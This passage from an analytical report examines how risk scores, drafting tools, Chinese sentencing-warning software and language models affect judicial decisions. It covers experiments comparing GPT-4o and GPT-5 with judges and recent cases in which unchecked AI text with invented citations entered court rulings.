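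The study also shows that judges in this city could overrule the machine without listening to the defendant. They usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that contained the score. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

### What the review concludes

Laboratory experiments have had similar results to the court studies. In a 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's advice and changed their answer in 7% of cases. In another 2019 experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm, so they must have rejected some good advice.

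The 7% should be interpreted as carefully as the 70% agreement in Wisconsin, because people have no reason to change an answer that the advice supports. If the advice had matched 70% of the first answers, changing 7% of answers would mean switching to the advice in nearly a quarter of the disagreements, close to the rate in Wisconsin.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. They think the decline in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias, although they want more studies that follow judges over time. This is a fair reading of the research on risk scores. Over-reliance is harmful when judges accept wrong advice in cases they would otherwise have got right, and the only randomized trial found no overall increase in errors.

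But these scores were fairly crude, which made them easy to dismiss. Researchers often rate such tools by how likely they are to score a random person who goes on to misbehave as riskier than a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The bail-tool studies in the review found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Judges might rely more on a tool that was usually right, and they would often be correct to do so. The danger is that they would get out of the habit of looking for mistakes and miss the few that the tool made.

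### Why a draft is harder to reject than a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excludes drafting tools, and there are good reasons not to extend its conclusion to them. A risk score gives the judge one more piece of information, but the judge still has to make the decision, and disagreeing with the score takes no longer than agreeing. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to keep following their own priorities unless departing from a recommendation carries a meaningful penalty. Rejecting a draft carries such a penalty because the judge loses the time it was supposed to save.

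In the earlier example of a judge with a 480-minute day, rejecting an unusable draft adds 25 minutes of work, because the judge has to spend 30 minutes writing instead of 5 editing.

| Daily target | Minutes left if every draft is usable | Drafts the judge has time to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases | 120 | 4 |
| 10 cases | 30 | 1 |
| 12 cases | 60 short | 0 |

At 10 cases a day, a judge who finds two bad drafts has time to rewrite only one. The other case has to wait, or the judge has to convince themselves that the draft is good enough. At 12 cases, the judge is already short of time, and every rejection makes the shortage worse. Raising the target therefore makes it harder to overrule the tool, even if the tool and the judge's attitude stay the same. Minor flaws take less time to fix because the judge can repair a paragraph and keep the rest, but a draft that reaches the wrong result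 or misses the main argument usually needs much more work.

Research on automation bias gives some support to this concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 review, published in a medical informatics journal, which found that people's responses to computer advice depend on their workload and on how they think. However, haste alone doesn't seem to make judges defer. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked very quickly and still overrode the score in almost a fifth of cases, but overriding it required no extra work. In the study mentioned earlier, busy US judges did follow the federal sentencing guidelines more closely, but departing from those does take extra work. The two findings come from different courts and decisions, but both fit the idea that judges defer mainly when disagreeing takes extra work.

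A draft can also influence how a judge sees the case, because it selects and orders the facts and emphasizes some arguments over others. The PSA produces only a few numbers, which the judge considers alongside the facts. A judge may reject a draft's conclusion but keep its account of what happened. This makes overrides harder to count, because a judge can accept most of a draft and rewrite a single paragraph, which may be the one that decides the case. Judges can also ask a language model for a decision outright, as some did in the Pakistani trial, while a risk score covers only one narrow question.

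### Law students and unpaid debts

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested AI recommendations on work closer to ordinary judging. It studied Los Angeles cases in which a company that had bought a debt asked to win by default after the defendant didn't reply. Defendants reply in only 6% of debt collection cases there, so the court's check is often their only protection. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

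Courts miss many defects in requests for default judgment. Researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the debt was too old, and reduced the amount in another 10%. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to justify rejection, but the court had rejected none for the defects the researchers were looking for.

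The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to assess whether a case meets each of seven requirements. Every recommendation comes with quotations from the case file that the user can open and check. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. The table gives the share of correct answers on five of the requirements.

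| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than students without it. They usually did slightly better than the tool alone, and Worledge and colleagues report that they caught most of its wrong recommendations. For most requirements, the researchers also found some over-reliance, where students with the tool accepted a wrong answer in cases that students without it had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from the tool's good advice.

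The benefits for debtors are less certain, because few cases had serious defects. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students without the tool rejected 8 of these and students with it rejected 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement was clearer when the company had asked for too much money. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18 such cases, compared with 11 without it.

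This is encouraging evidence that a recommendation can make a hurried check better as well as faster, although the students weren't very hurried. By the paper's averages, they spent a little over four minutes on the seven requirements with the tool and a little under six without it, both well inside the limit. The court's attorneys already take about four minutes without the tool. If the court used the tool to cut that to three, its staff would have less time to open the quotations than the students had.

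The tool also avoided the main problem with drafts. A student who disagreed with it could choose "not satisfied" instead of "satisfied" without any extra writing. Because the tool answered a fixed list of questions, it could not skip one, whereas a draft judgment can leave out an argument.

### Two trials of drafts and summaries

Worledge and colleagues also summarize two earlier trials, both from 2024. In the first, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments, with or without GPT-4. The model saved a lot of time and changed the quality of the work little or not at all. Courts that buy drafting tools hope for the same result. But a student who drafts with a chatbot is the text's author and has no earlier view of the case to defend, while a judge who reviews a draft has to decide whether to adopt it.

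In the second study, Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students read legal complaints. Students whose copies had important passages highlighted by AI finished 30% faster, with no measured drop in quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the whole complaint in view, so a court that wants to save reading time could try it before replacing the parties' words with a summary.

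As Worledge and colleagues describe them, neither trial measured how often readers accepted a text containing a serious error. That would require researchers to plant errors, such as a missing defence, and vary how much time readers have to find them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. But as the Wisconsin trial showed, the rate of agreement is informative only when compared with how often people who haven't seen the recommendation reach the same decision, or when the recommendation is known to be wrong.

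### What judges say about their own use

Surveys can show how many judges use a tool, but they are a poor guide to how much it influences them. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the risk score when sentencing for nonviolent crimes. Another 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience, and one judge dismissed the score by saying, "I also don't go to psychics". Yet the score's measurable effect at the cut-off had largely disappeared after the first few years. Many judges apparently considered the score and then decided as they would have without it.

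With drafting tools, the same gap could run in the opposite direction. A judge may sincerely report reviewing every draft but have signed most of them after a quick read. The Pakistani judges' survey answers about using generative AI also don't show how often they rejected what it wrote. Usage logs would be more informative, especially if they recorded how long each draft was open before the judge signed it. If judges spend less time on each draft and reject fewer of them at the end of the month, when targets fall due, time pressure is the most likely reason.

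## Does comparison with past cases push judges towards uniform outcomes?

Chinese courts use software that compares a case with past ones and, in some places, warns the judge when a draft ruling falls outside the usual range. Judges who depart from the usual sentence may have to justify it to the court's leaders, whereas US judges can ignore a risk score without consequence. This pressure probably makes Chinese rulings more alike, though no published study appears to have measured by how much. Language models that decide test cases on their own also tend to rule more uniformly than human judges.

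### What the software compares

Yu and Du (2019), who founded the legal website China Justice Observer, wrote that a surge in lawsuits and the policy of "similar judgments for similar cases" were forcing Chinese courts to consider AI. The policy is meant to ensure equal treatment, so that two people who commit the same theft in the same circumstances don't get different sentences because they came before different judges.

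The simplest tool is a search engine. Du explains that the Supreme People's Court wants judges to look for similar cases before they rule, so that they apply consistent criteria. Under the Court's 2020 guidance, cases are similar if they share basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. Judges must search in certain situations, for instance when there is no settled rule or when a court leader requests a search. If a party relies on one of the Court's official "guiding cases", the judge must also say in the reasons whether it applies. The party then gets an answer that a hurried judge might otherwise have left out.

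According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a judge using a sentencing tool in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood-alcohol level and the amount of damage, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard this average, in line with the official position that AI may only assist. But the average reflects only the listed factors, so unless they include emergencies, a driver who was rushing an injured child to hospital would get the same figure as one coming home from a bar.

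Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* cites an official 2023 report that over 97% of Chinese courts had software that automatically suggests similar cases, and 91% had sentencing tools. These figures count the courts that have the software and give little indication of how often judges use it.

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its first language model, Faxin. It was trained on data from a database of almost 160 million decisions, a newer collection of selected and edited cases, a legal reference library and an internal service that answers court staff's questions about the law. The model is marketed as keeping to a "correct political orientation". The Blavatnik School of Government reports that Shenzhen's drafting system is built on the Court's AI model, so a tendency in that model could affect judgments in many places at once.

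It is unclear how the Court tested Faxin. Sprick describes how other models performed on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI. They predicted criminal sentences remarkably well but were much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it. Such a model could give a judge the usual sentence without being able to explain why it is right. Newer models are much better at applying legal rules, as the experiments described below show.

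### What happens after a warning

The high court of Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the one the judge has chosen. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if the threshold were 30% and the platform predicted 10 months, a judge who planned to impose 14 would get a warning, because 14 is 40% above the prediction.

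Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that Chinese judges who receive such alerts must justify the deviation to the court's leaders before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose a correction. Because judges give this explanation internally, the defendant may never learn that the software predicted a different sentence. Requiring judges to explain a departure is reasonable in itself. Brazil's procedure code requires much the same of a judge who departs from a precedent that a party relied on, but that judge gives the explanation in the judgment, where the losing party can read it and appeal.

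Justifying a departure from the usual range also takes time. In the earlier example of a judge with a 480-minute day and a drafting tool, a target of 10 cases a day leaves 30 minutes to spare. If each justification takes 15 minutes, the judge has time for two departures a day. A target of 12 leaves no time for any, so a judge under pressure to close cases has a reason to stay within the usual range even if no leader objects.

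Court leaders have their own reasons for wanting these warnings. Papagianneas (2023) explains in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that leaders used to sign off on judgments drafted by judges below them. Reforms that began in 2014 took this power away and made judges answerable for life for the quality of their cases. Leaders then worried that rulings were becoming less consistent and feared losing control of sensitive cases. They must still supervise four kinds of case, including those whose outcome may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one.

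In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, a platform identifies these cases automatically and sends them to a court leader, who must respond by choosing from a fixed list of measures. The leader can follow the case's progress, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to report, or replace the judge. A leader who disagrees with the ruling can't change it directly, but can send the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee, a senior body that discusses difficult cases.

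The platform also restricts court leaders. It records what they do and why, and the court's rules forbid them to give judges oral instructions. Under the old system, they could influence a ruling with far less scrutiny, and corruption was widespread. A recorded request to reconsider is an improvement for a party whose case might once have depended on what a court president told the judge in private.

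### Luo's case that the software teaches judges to conform

Luo argues that these systems are a form of management. Chinese courts must process millions of cases a year, and the Communist Party has long regarded judges' discretion as a political risk. Software that speeds up cases while flagging unusual rulings addresses both problems. In Luo's account, judges start with the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it, instead of reasoning from the facts. Because they must justify departing from the recommendation but not following it, they learn to conform in routine cases as well as political ones.

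Luo bases this on fieldwork and official documents. One provincial high court described a shift "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice", because they had little room to add their own views before the judgment was final. Litigants said filing software that screens claims by keyword might reject complex or unusual ones.

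These accounts make the mechanism believable, but Luo doesn't report how many judges gave them or how often a warning changed a ruling. The claim that leaders want more control has firmer support. Court officials wrote the reports that Papagianneas studied as models for other courts, and they openly present supervision as a purpose of the software. They also complain that some local courts barely used one of the platforms, in Jiangxi province. Papagianneas cautions that the reports can't show how judges have responded, including what they do to avoid or resist being watched.

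### Shanghai's 206 system

The best available figures come from Shanghai, where the high court and the technology company iFlytek built a system called 206 for criminal cases. One part checks that the file contains every required piece of evidence. This can protect defendants, because weak or illegal evidence is one of the main causes of the wrongful convictions the system was meant to address. Another part finds similar cases and predicts sentences. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's work history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect, so its predictions are less crude than the average sentence for the offence.

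Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, analysed data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences prosecutors recommended with AI's help and 65.6% of those recommended without it.

Prosecutors alone could have produced the ten-point gap, without any deference by judges. The system learned from past verdicts, so it should help prosecutors predict the sentence a judge would have imposed anyway. Judges would then accept more of the prosecutors' recommendations without changing how they sentence. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in simple cases, which would explain some of the gap and some of the time saved. To find out whether judges have changed, a researcher would need to compare sentences in similar cases with and without the system.

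Wu and Lin found clearer signs of influence among prosecutors. Those who had seen a predicted sentence found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have warranted a different one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The prediction can also influence the defendant. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through a procedure that offers leniency for a guilty plea. A prosecutor may show the defendant a prediction of, say, three to five years and offer the lower end in return for a plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. A defendant with an unusual case therefore has to decide whether to plead guilty without being able to check which cases the software matched to theirs.

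Wu and Lin suggest giving the defence access to the tools and having judges form a view before using them. If judges recorded that first view, the court could also measure how much the software changed their views.

### Why a narrower range of sentences proves little

Suppose a city's sentences for one kind of theft have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 months. Some of the spread comes from differences between the cases and some from differences between the judges. If the two are unrelated, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so 4 months from the cases and 3 months from the judges give a total of 5. After the court installs a warning system, the total falls to 4 months. The table lists three possible explanations for the drop.

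| | Spread due to the facts | Spread due to the judge | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 4.0 months | 3.0 months | 5.0 months |
| After, if judges adopt a common standard | 4.0 months | 0 | 4.0 months |
| After, if judges pay less attention to the facts | 2.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.0 months |
| After, if leaders impose their own standard | 4.0 months | 0 | 4.0 months |

An official who looked only at the total would report the same success in all three situations. If judges adopt a common standard, defendants gain because their sentences no longer depend on which judge they get. If judges pay less attention to the facts, defendants lose part of their individualized hearing, and their sentences still depend on the judge. If leaders impose their own standard, the sentences may be equally consistent, but someone who didn't hear the case has influenced the result.

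Courts that assign cases to judges at random could measure how much of the variation in sentences comes from differences between judges by comparing each judge's average sentence. To measure attention to the facts, researchers would have to read the files and look for circumstances that the software doesn't record, such as the fact that a thief stole medicine for a sick parent. If such circumstances shortened sentences before the warnings but no longer do, judges have become less attentive to them.

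Researchers can't tell from sentences alone whether a common standard came from the judges or from their leaders. They need the judge's first draft, the warning, the justification, the leader's response and the final ruling. Yibin's platform already records the leaders' side of this process. If leaders accept nearly every justification, the warnings may only be prompting judges to reconsider. If judges usually give way after a leader gets involved, Luo's argument is much stronger.

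Researchers could also test this by comparing drafts just below Jiangsu's fixed threshold with drafts just above it, as Stevenson and Doleac did with the cut-off for Virginia's risk score. Judges who know where the threshold is might choose sentences just inside it to avoid the warning. That would spoil the comparison, but an unusual number of sentences just inside the threshold would be evidence that judges were adjusting them to avoid having to explain.

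### How GPT-4o decided a war-crimes appeal

Judges who consult a language model might converge even without warnings, if the model tends to give the standard answer. The war-crimes experiment by Posner and Saran, first released in January 2025, is relevant because it compared GPT-4o's decisions with those of the 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the simulated appeal, a military chief had supported an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether support had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes to count as aiding them. Some participants received a real precedent that did not require this, which favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that did, which favoured reversing it. The defendant had either worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal, depending on the version of the case.

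The researchers ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
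| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges, who upheld more convictions when the precedent counted against upholding them. But it wasn't especially strict. Switching to a precedent against upholding lowered the rate at which it upheld convictions by 22 percentage points, a smaller drop than the students showed, and it still upheld about three-quarters of those convictions. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards affirming. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding. Only a handful of judges decided that version, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions.

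Some of the judges' variation was plain error. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they decided, which GPT-4o never did. However, the judges had only an hour. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who declined to follow it wasn't necessarily wrong.

Attempts to make GPT-4o more flexible mostly changed how it explained its decisions. When the researchers told it to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the defendant's good conduct and then dismissed it. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, a judge who considers a ruling's consequences as well as the rules. It still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, but justified this with the practical realities of war. A court that instructs its drafting tool to consider individual circumstances might likewise get judgments that discuss them more without giving them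 more weight.

Of 14 further runs of the experiment, which used seven models at different randomness settings, 12 produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy influenced some of the newer models, though in one run it worked against the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the furthest from the judges, differing from them by about 60 percentage points on average. It was closer to the students but still differed from them by 33 points.

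### A car accident and two states' laws

A second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided earlier. A passenger was injured in an accident, and the damages for pain and similar harm came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the one where both parties lived.

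In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer that the designers considered correct, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges chose it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party made no significant difference to the judges or the models. But the judges seemed reluctant to limit an injured person's compensation, since they applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%.

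Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were mistakes. South Dakota's standard lists several connections for a judge to consider, and one judge chose Kansas because the car had been rented there and the passenger had been treated there. The experiment counts this choice as an error, although the judge was weighing the facts of the case. GPT-5 never used this flexibility. Whether its consistency is a strength depends on whether South Dakota chose a flexible standard because it wanted judges to reach different answers in cases like this one.

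In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judgments, which leave out many of the real motives and pressures behind decisions. He also treated the models' resemblance to law students as a weakness, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since students may well be right about a case with a clear rule. Both experiments had the model decide alone, so they don't show how far a judge who consulted a model would follow it.

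Agreement is a poor test of accuracy, as results from an older model, GPT-4.1, show. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always favoured the law of the state where both parties lived. It was completely consistent but wrong in half the cases. If every Wyoming judge consulted that model and followed its advice, their rulings would all agree, and a higher court looking for conflicting decisions would find nothing to correct.

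## What happens when a judge does not check the AI's text?

Usually someone outside the judge's office notices a mistake, a court has to replace or review the decision, and the parties wait longer for a valid one. Courts in the United States, Argentina, Brazil and India have all issued decisions containing AI text that nobody had properly checked. In most of the known cases, people discovered the AI text because it contained an invented precedent or quotation. It is much harder to notice that a decision has ignored a party's argument, so these cases show that checking sometimes fails, but not how often.

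### Two drafts that skipped review

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in the opinion, which Grassley (2025), chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that weren't in them. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These invented statements were much more serious than citation errors because the lawsuit was about what the company had told investors.

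Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of the judge's office, and that the office had then published an early draft by mistake. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter. In August, he issued a corrected opinion with the same result.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem that July with an order temporarily blocking a state law. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public documents in the case. According to the news site MeriTalk, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with it. The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight", because an early draft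 had again gone out without review. He mentioned a "very busy docket" in his letter but didn't give it as the cause.

Both judges signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Each had a chance to catch the errors before signing, so the missed reviews explain only part of what happened.

### Orders written by one side's lawyer

In many US state courts, judges commonly have a lawyer for one of the parties prepare the order (Reason, 2025). This practice is much older than AI, and it saves the judge time, as a drafting tool does. But it also lets a lawyer's unchecked AI text become the court's decision.

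Nimat Shahid asked a court in Georgia to reopen a divorce granted in July 2022. She had moved to Texas, and her husband had given notice of the case only by publication. Shahid said he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The trial court refused her request in an order that cited two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written the order, since she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When Shahid pointed out the nonexistent cases on appeal, Lynch responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

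The appeals court set the order aside in June 2025, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. In *SHAHID v. ESAAM*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote that the court could only speculate about whether AI had produced the brief, and made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. The court also said the fake citations made it impossible to review the ruling meaningfully. Shahid's complaint was that the divorce had gone ahead without her, and almost three years later she still had no valid answer to it.

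The second Georgia case involved Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor, used AI to draft the state's briefs against a new trial and a proposed order denying one. The trial judge issued the order in September 2025. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Payne's lawyer hadn't noticed the false citations. They came to light six months later, when a justice of the state's Supreme Court asked Leslie about them at a hearing, as Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* reports.

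The court first listed nine bad citations in the order, to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point. Leslie then rechecked the briefs and admitted to twelve more, and the court found another that Leslie had missed. In its opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the court counted at least eleven bad citations in the order. It suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared. Leslie maintained that the errors didn't affect whether the ruling was correct. Payne's lawyer complained to Reuters that the misconduct was delaying the appeal (Scarcella, 2026).

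A month later, Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another lawyer-drafted order that contained AI errors, according to *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026). The false citations in these orders show that the judges hadn't looked up the cases cited. A judge who signs an order with eleven bad citations might just as easily sign one that misdescribes what a witness said, an error that can happen without AI. The lawyer who writes the order wants one side to win and has little reason to include the other side's best argument.

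### A chatbot's sentence in a criminal conviction

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence had challenged the two main pieces of evidence, footage from neighbourhood cameras and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The judge left the words "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" just above the part of the judgment that rejected these challenges.

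The appeal judges noticed the sentence while reviewing the case and annulled the conviction on their own initiative. In *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), the judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel wrote that the judge had probably delegated the decision. They argued that without the instructions given to the chatbot, neither they nor the parties could trace the judge's reasoning. They also thought the judge seemed to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid.

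The leftover sentence is weaker evidence of delegation than the appeal judges suggest. "Re-edited" implies that the chatbot was revising an existing text, which the judge may have written. The leftover sentence does show that the judge signed the page without reading it carefully.

In March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment. *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* holds that appeal courts review the reasons a judge has stated, and that how the judge arrived at them is secret. Judges don't have to account for every book, precedent or tool they consulted. The court's rules on AI still bind them, but breaking those rules voids a judgment only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or actually harms a party.

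This approach protects judges from defending their private notes, and it prevents a retrial over a clumsy sentence. But it makes delegation almost impossible to prove, because a party can't show that someone or something else made the decision without knowing how it was reached. The approach also differs less from the Georgia rulings than it seems, because the Georgia orders relied on cases that didn't exist, which made their stated reasons defective whoever had written them. In Chubut, the only obvious defect was the leftover sentence.

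The highest court sent the case to a new panel of appeal judges because the first panel had annulled the conviction without ruling on the defendant's other complaints. Nine months after the conviction, no appeal court had decided whether the evidence was good enough.

In a Colombian trial for sexual offences, the defence found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before the trial had ended, according to El Cronista. The draft already assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled in favour of the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A judge could write a conviction too early without AI, but a tool that produces one in minutes makes this easier. Checking the draft's accuracy later would not give the defendant an individualized hearing if the judge had already made up their mind.

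### Invented precedents in Brazil and India

In 2023 Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the Brazilian state of Acre, issued a ruling that cited nonexistent decisions of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ). Rodrigues told the National Council of Justice (CNJ) that a "trusted advisor" had written it with ChatGPT's help. The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reports that he called it a "mere mistake" and blamed "the work overload facing judges". The losing party's lawyer had discovered and reported the false precedents, according to Neri's *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (2023). The oversight office of the regional court, the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região, then advised judges in *Circular COGER 33/2023* (2023) not to search for precedents with open AI tools that the judiciary hadn't approved. The circular doesn't record what happened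 to the losing party.

In August 2025 a junior judge in Vijayawada, in southern India, cited four fake judgments when rejecting the defendants' objection to an official survey of a disputed property. The defendants noticed and went to the state's High Court, as The News' *India’s SC angry after junior judge cites fake AI-generated orders* (2026) reports. According to the legal website ApniLaw, the judge admitted using an AI tool for the first time to draft the order. Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) says instead that a litigant had cited the fake judgments. The judge's admission seems the better evidence, although both accounts could be partly true.

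*Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith and upheld the order despite its fake citations. This can be reasonable if real precedents support the same result, since a new order would only delay the case. But the defendants would have lost their objection on grounds they couldn't answer, because they couldn't show how their case differed from one that doesn't exist. India's Supreme Court was stricter in February 2026, saying that relying on fake judgments was misconduct and not just an error. Verdictum reports that it also barred the trial court from using the survey until the appeal was decided.

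### Who found the errors

| Decision | Who used the tool | Who noticed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, securities case | Intern | Defendants' lawyers | Intern broke the rules, draft skipped review |
| Mississippi, state law | Law clerk | Defendants | Draft skipped review |
| Georgia, divorce | Probably the husband's lawyer | The wife | None |
| Georgia, murder | Prosecutor | Supreme Court | Prosecutor hadn't verified the citations |
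| Chubut, robbery | Judge | Appeal judges | None in the two rulings |
| Acre, Brazil | Judge's adviser | Losing lawyer | Work overload |
| Vijayawada, India | Judge | Defendants | First use of an AI tool |

In all seven cases, the judge issued the decision before anyone noticed the problem. A party or its lawyer noticed it in five cases, and a higher court did in the other two. In most of the cases, the judge had signed text that somebody else had prepared with AI, and neither of them had checked it.

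Only the Brazilian judge blamed workload. The excuse is believable given Brazil's caseloads, but a judge under investigation has an obvious reason to offer it. The American judges, who were answering a senator, had a reason to avoid it, because admitting they were too busy to read their own rulings would have looked worse than blaming a misplaced draft. These explanations are therefore weak evidence of whether pressure to clear cases quickly played a part.

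The cases are also an imperfect guide to the tools that courts buy to reduce their backlogs, because the tools named in the accounts are public ones such as ChatGPT or Perplexity. In New Jersey, the intern wasn't allowed to use the tool. Official tools linked to a database of real judgments should produce fewer invented precedents, but their drafts could still leave out an argument.

### Why the known cases undercount errors

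A missing argument is harder to detect than a fake citation, which anyone with access to a legal database can expose in a minute. Even a reader who notices the omission can't tell whether a chatbot or the judge left the argument out. In Esquel, for example, the defence argued that a resemblance on camera meant little in a town where many people share the defendant's Mapuche ancestry. If a chatbot had dropped that argument from the judgment, the text would still have looked normal. The appeal judges admitted that without the leftover sentence they would never have discovered that the judge had used AI.

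Some invented citations must also go unnoticed. Payne's lawyer had good reason to look for mistakes in the order and still missed at least eleven bad citations. People without lawyers are less likely to check, and many never appeal. Litigants who notice too late may also lose the chance to object. Berman mentions another case in which a litigant forfeited the complaint that a court had relied on fictitious cases.

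Even when a court corrects an error, the public may not learn that AI caused it. Wingate first described the mistakes as "clerical" and explained the clerk's use of Perplexity only after Grassley asked. Both American judges also removed the faulty rulings from the public record so that nobody would rely on them, a sensible precaution that nevertheless makes such errors harder for researchers to count.

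A hypothetical example shows how misleading the known cases could be. Suppose unchecked AI text causes errors in 1,000 judgments a year, of which 100 cite a fake precedent and 900 ignore an argument or misread a fact. If parties notice half of the fake precedents and a tenth of the other errors, they find 50 fake precedents and 90 other errors. Only the fake precedents would be recognizable as AI errors, so the public would hear about 5% of the AI errors, all of them fake precedents. If a better tool stopped inventing precedents, the number of known cases would fall to zero while the other 900 errors remained.

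Even a complete count of errors wouldn't give an error rate without the total number of judgments that judges wrote with AI. Seven bad decisions would be alarming if that total were a hundred, but negligible if it were a million.

### Mistakes without AI, and one judge's careful use

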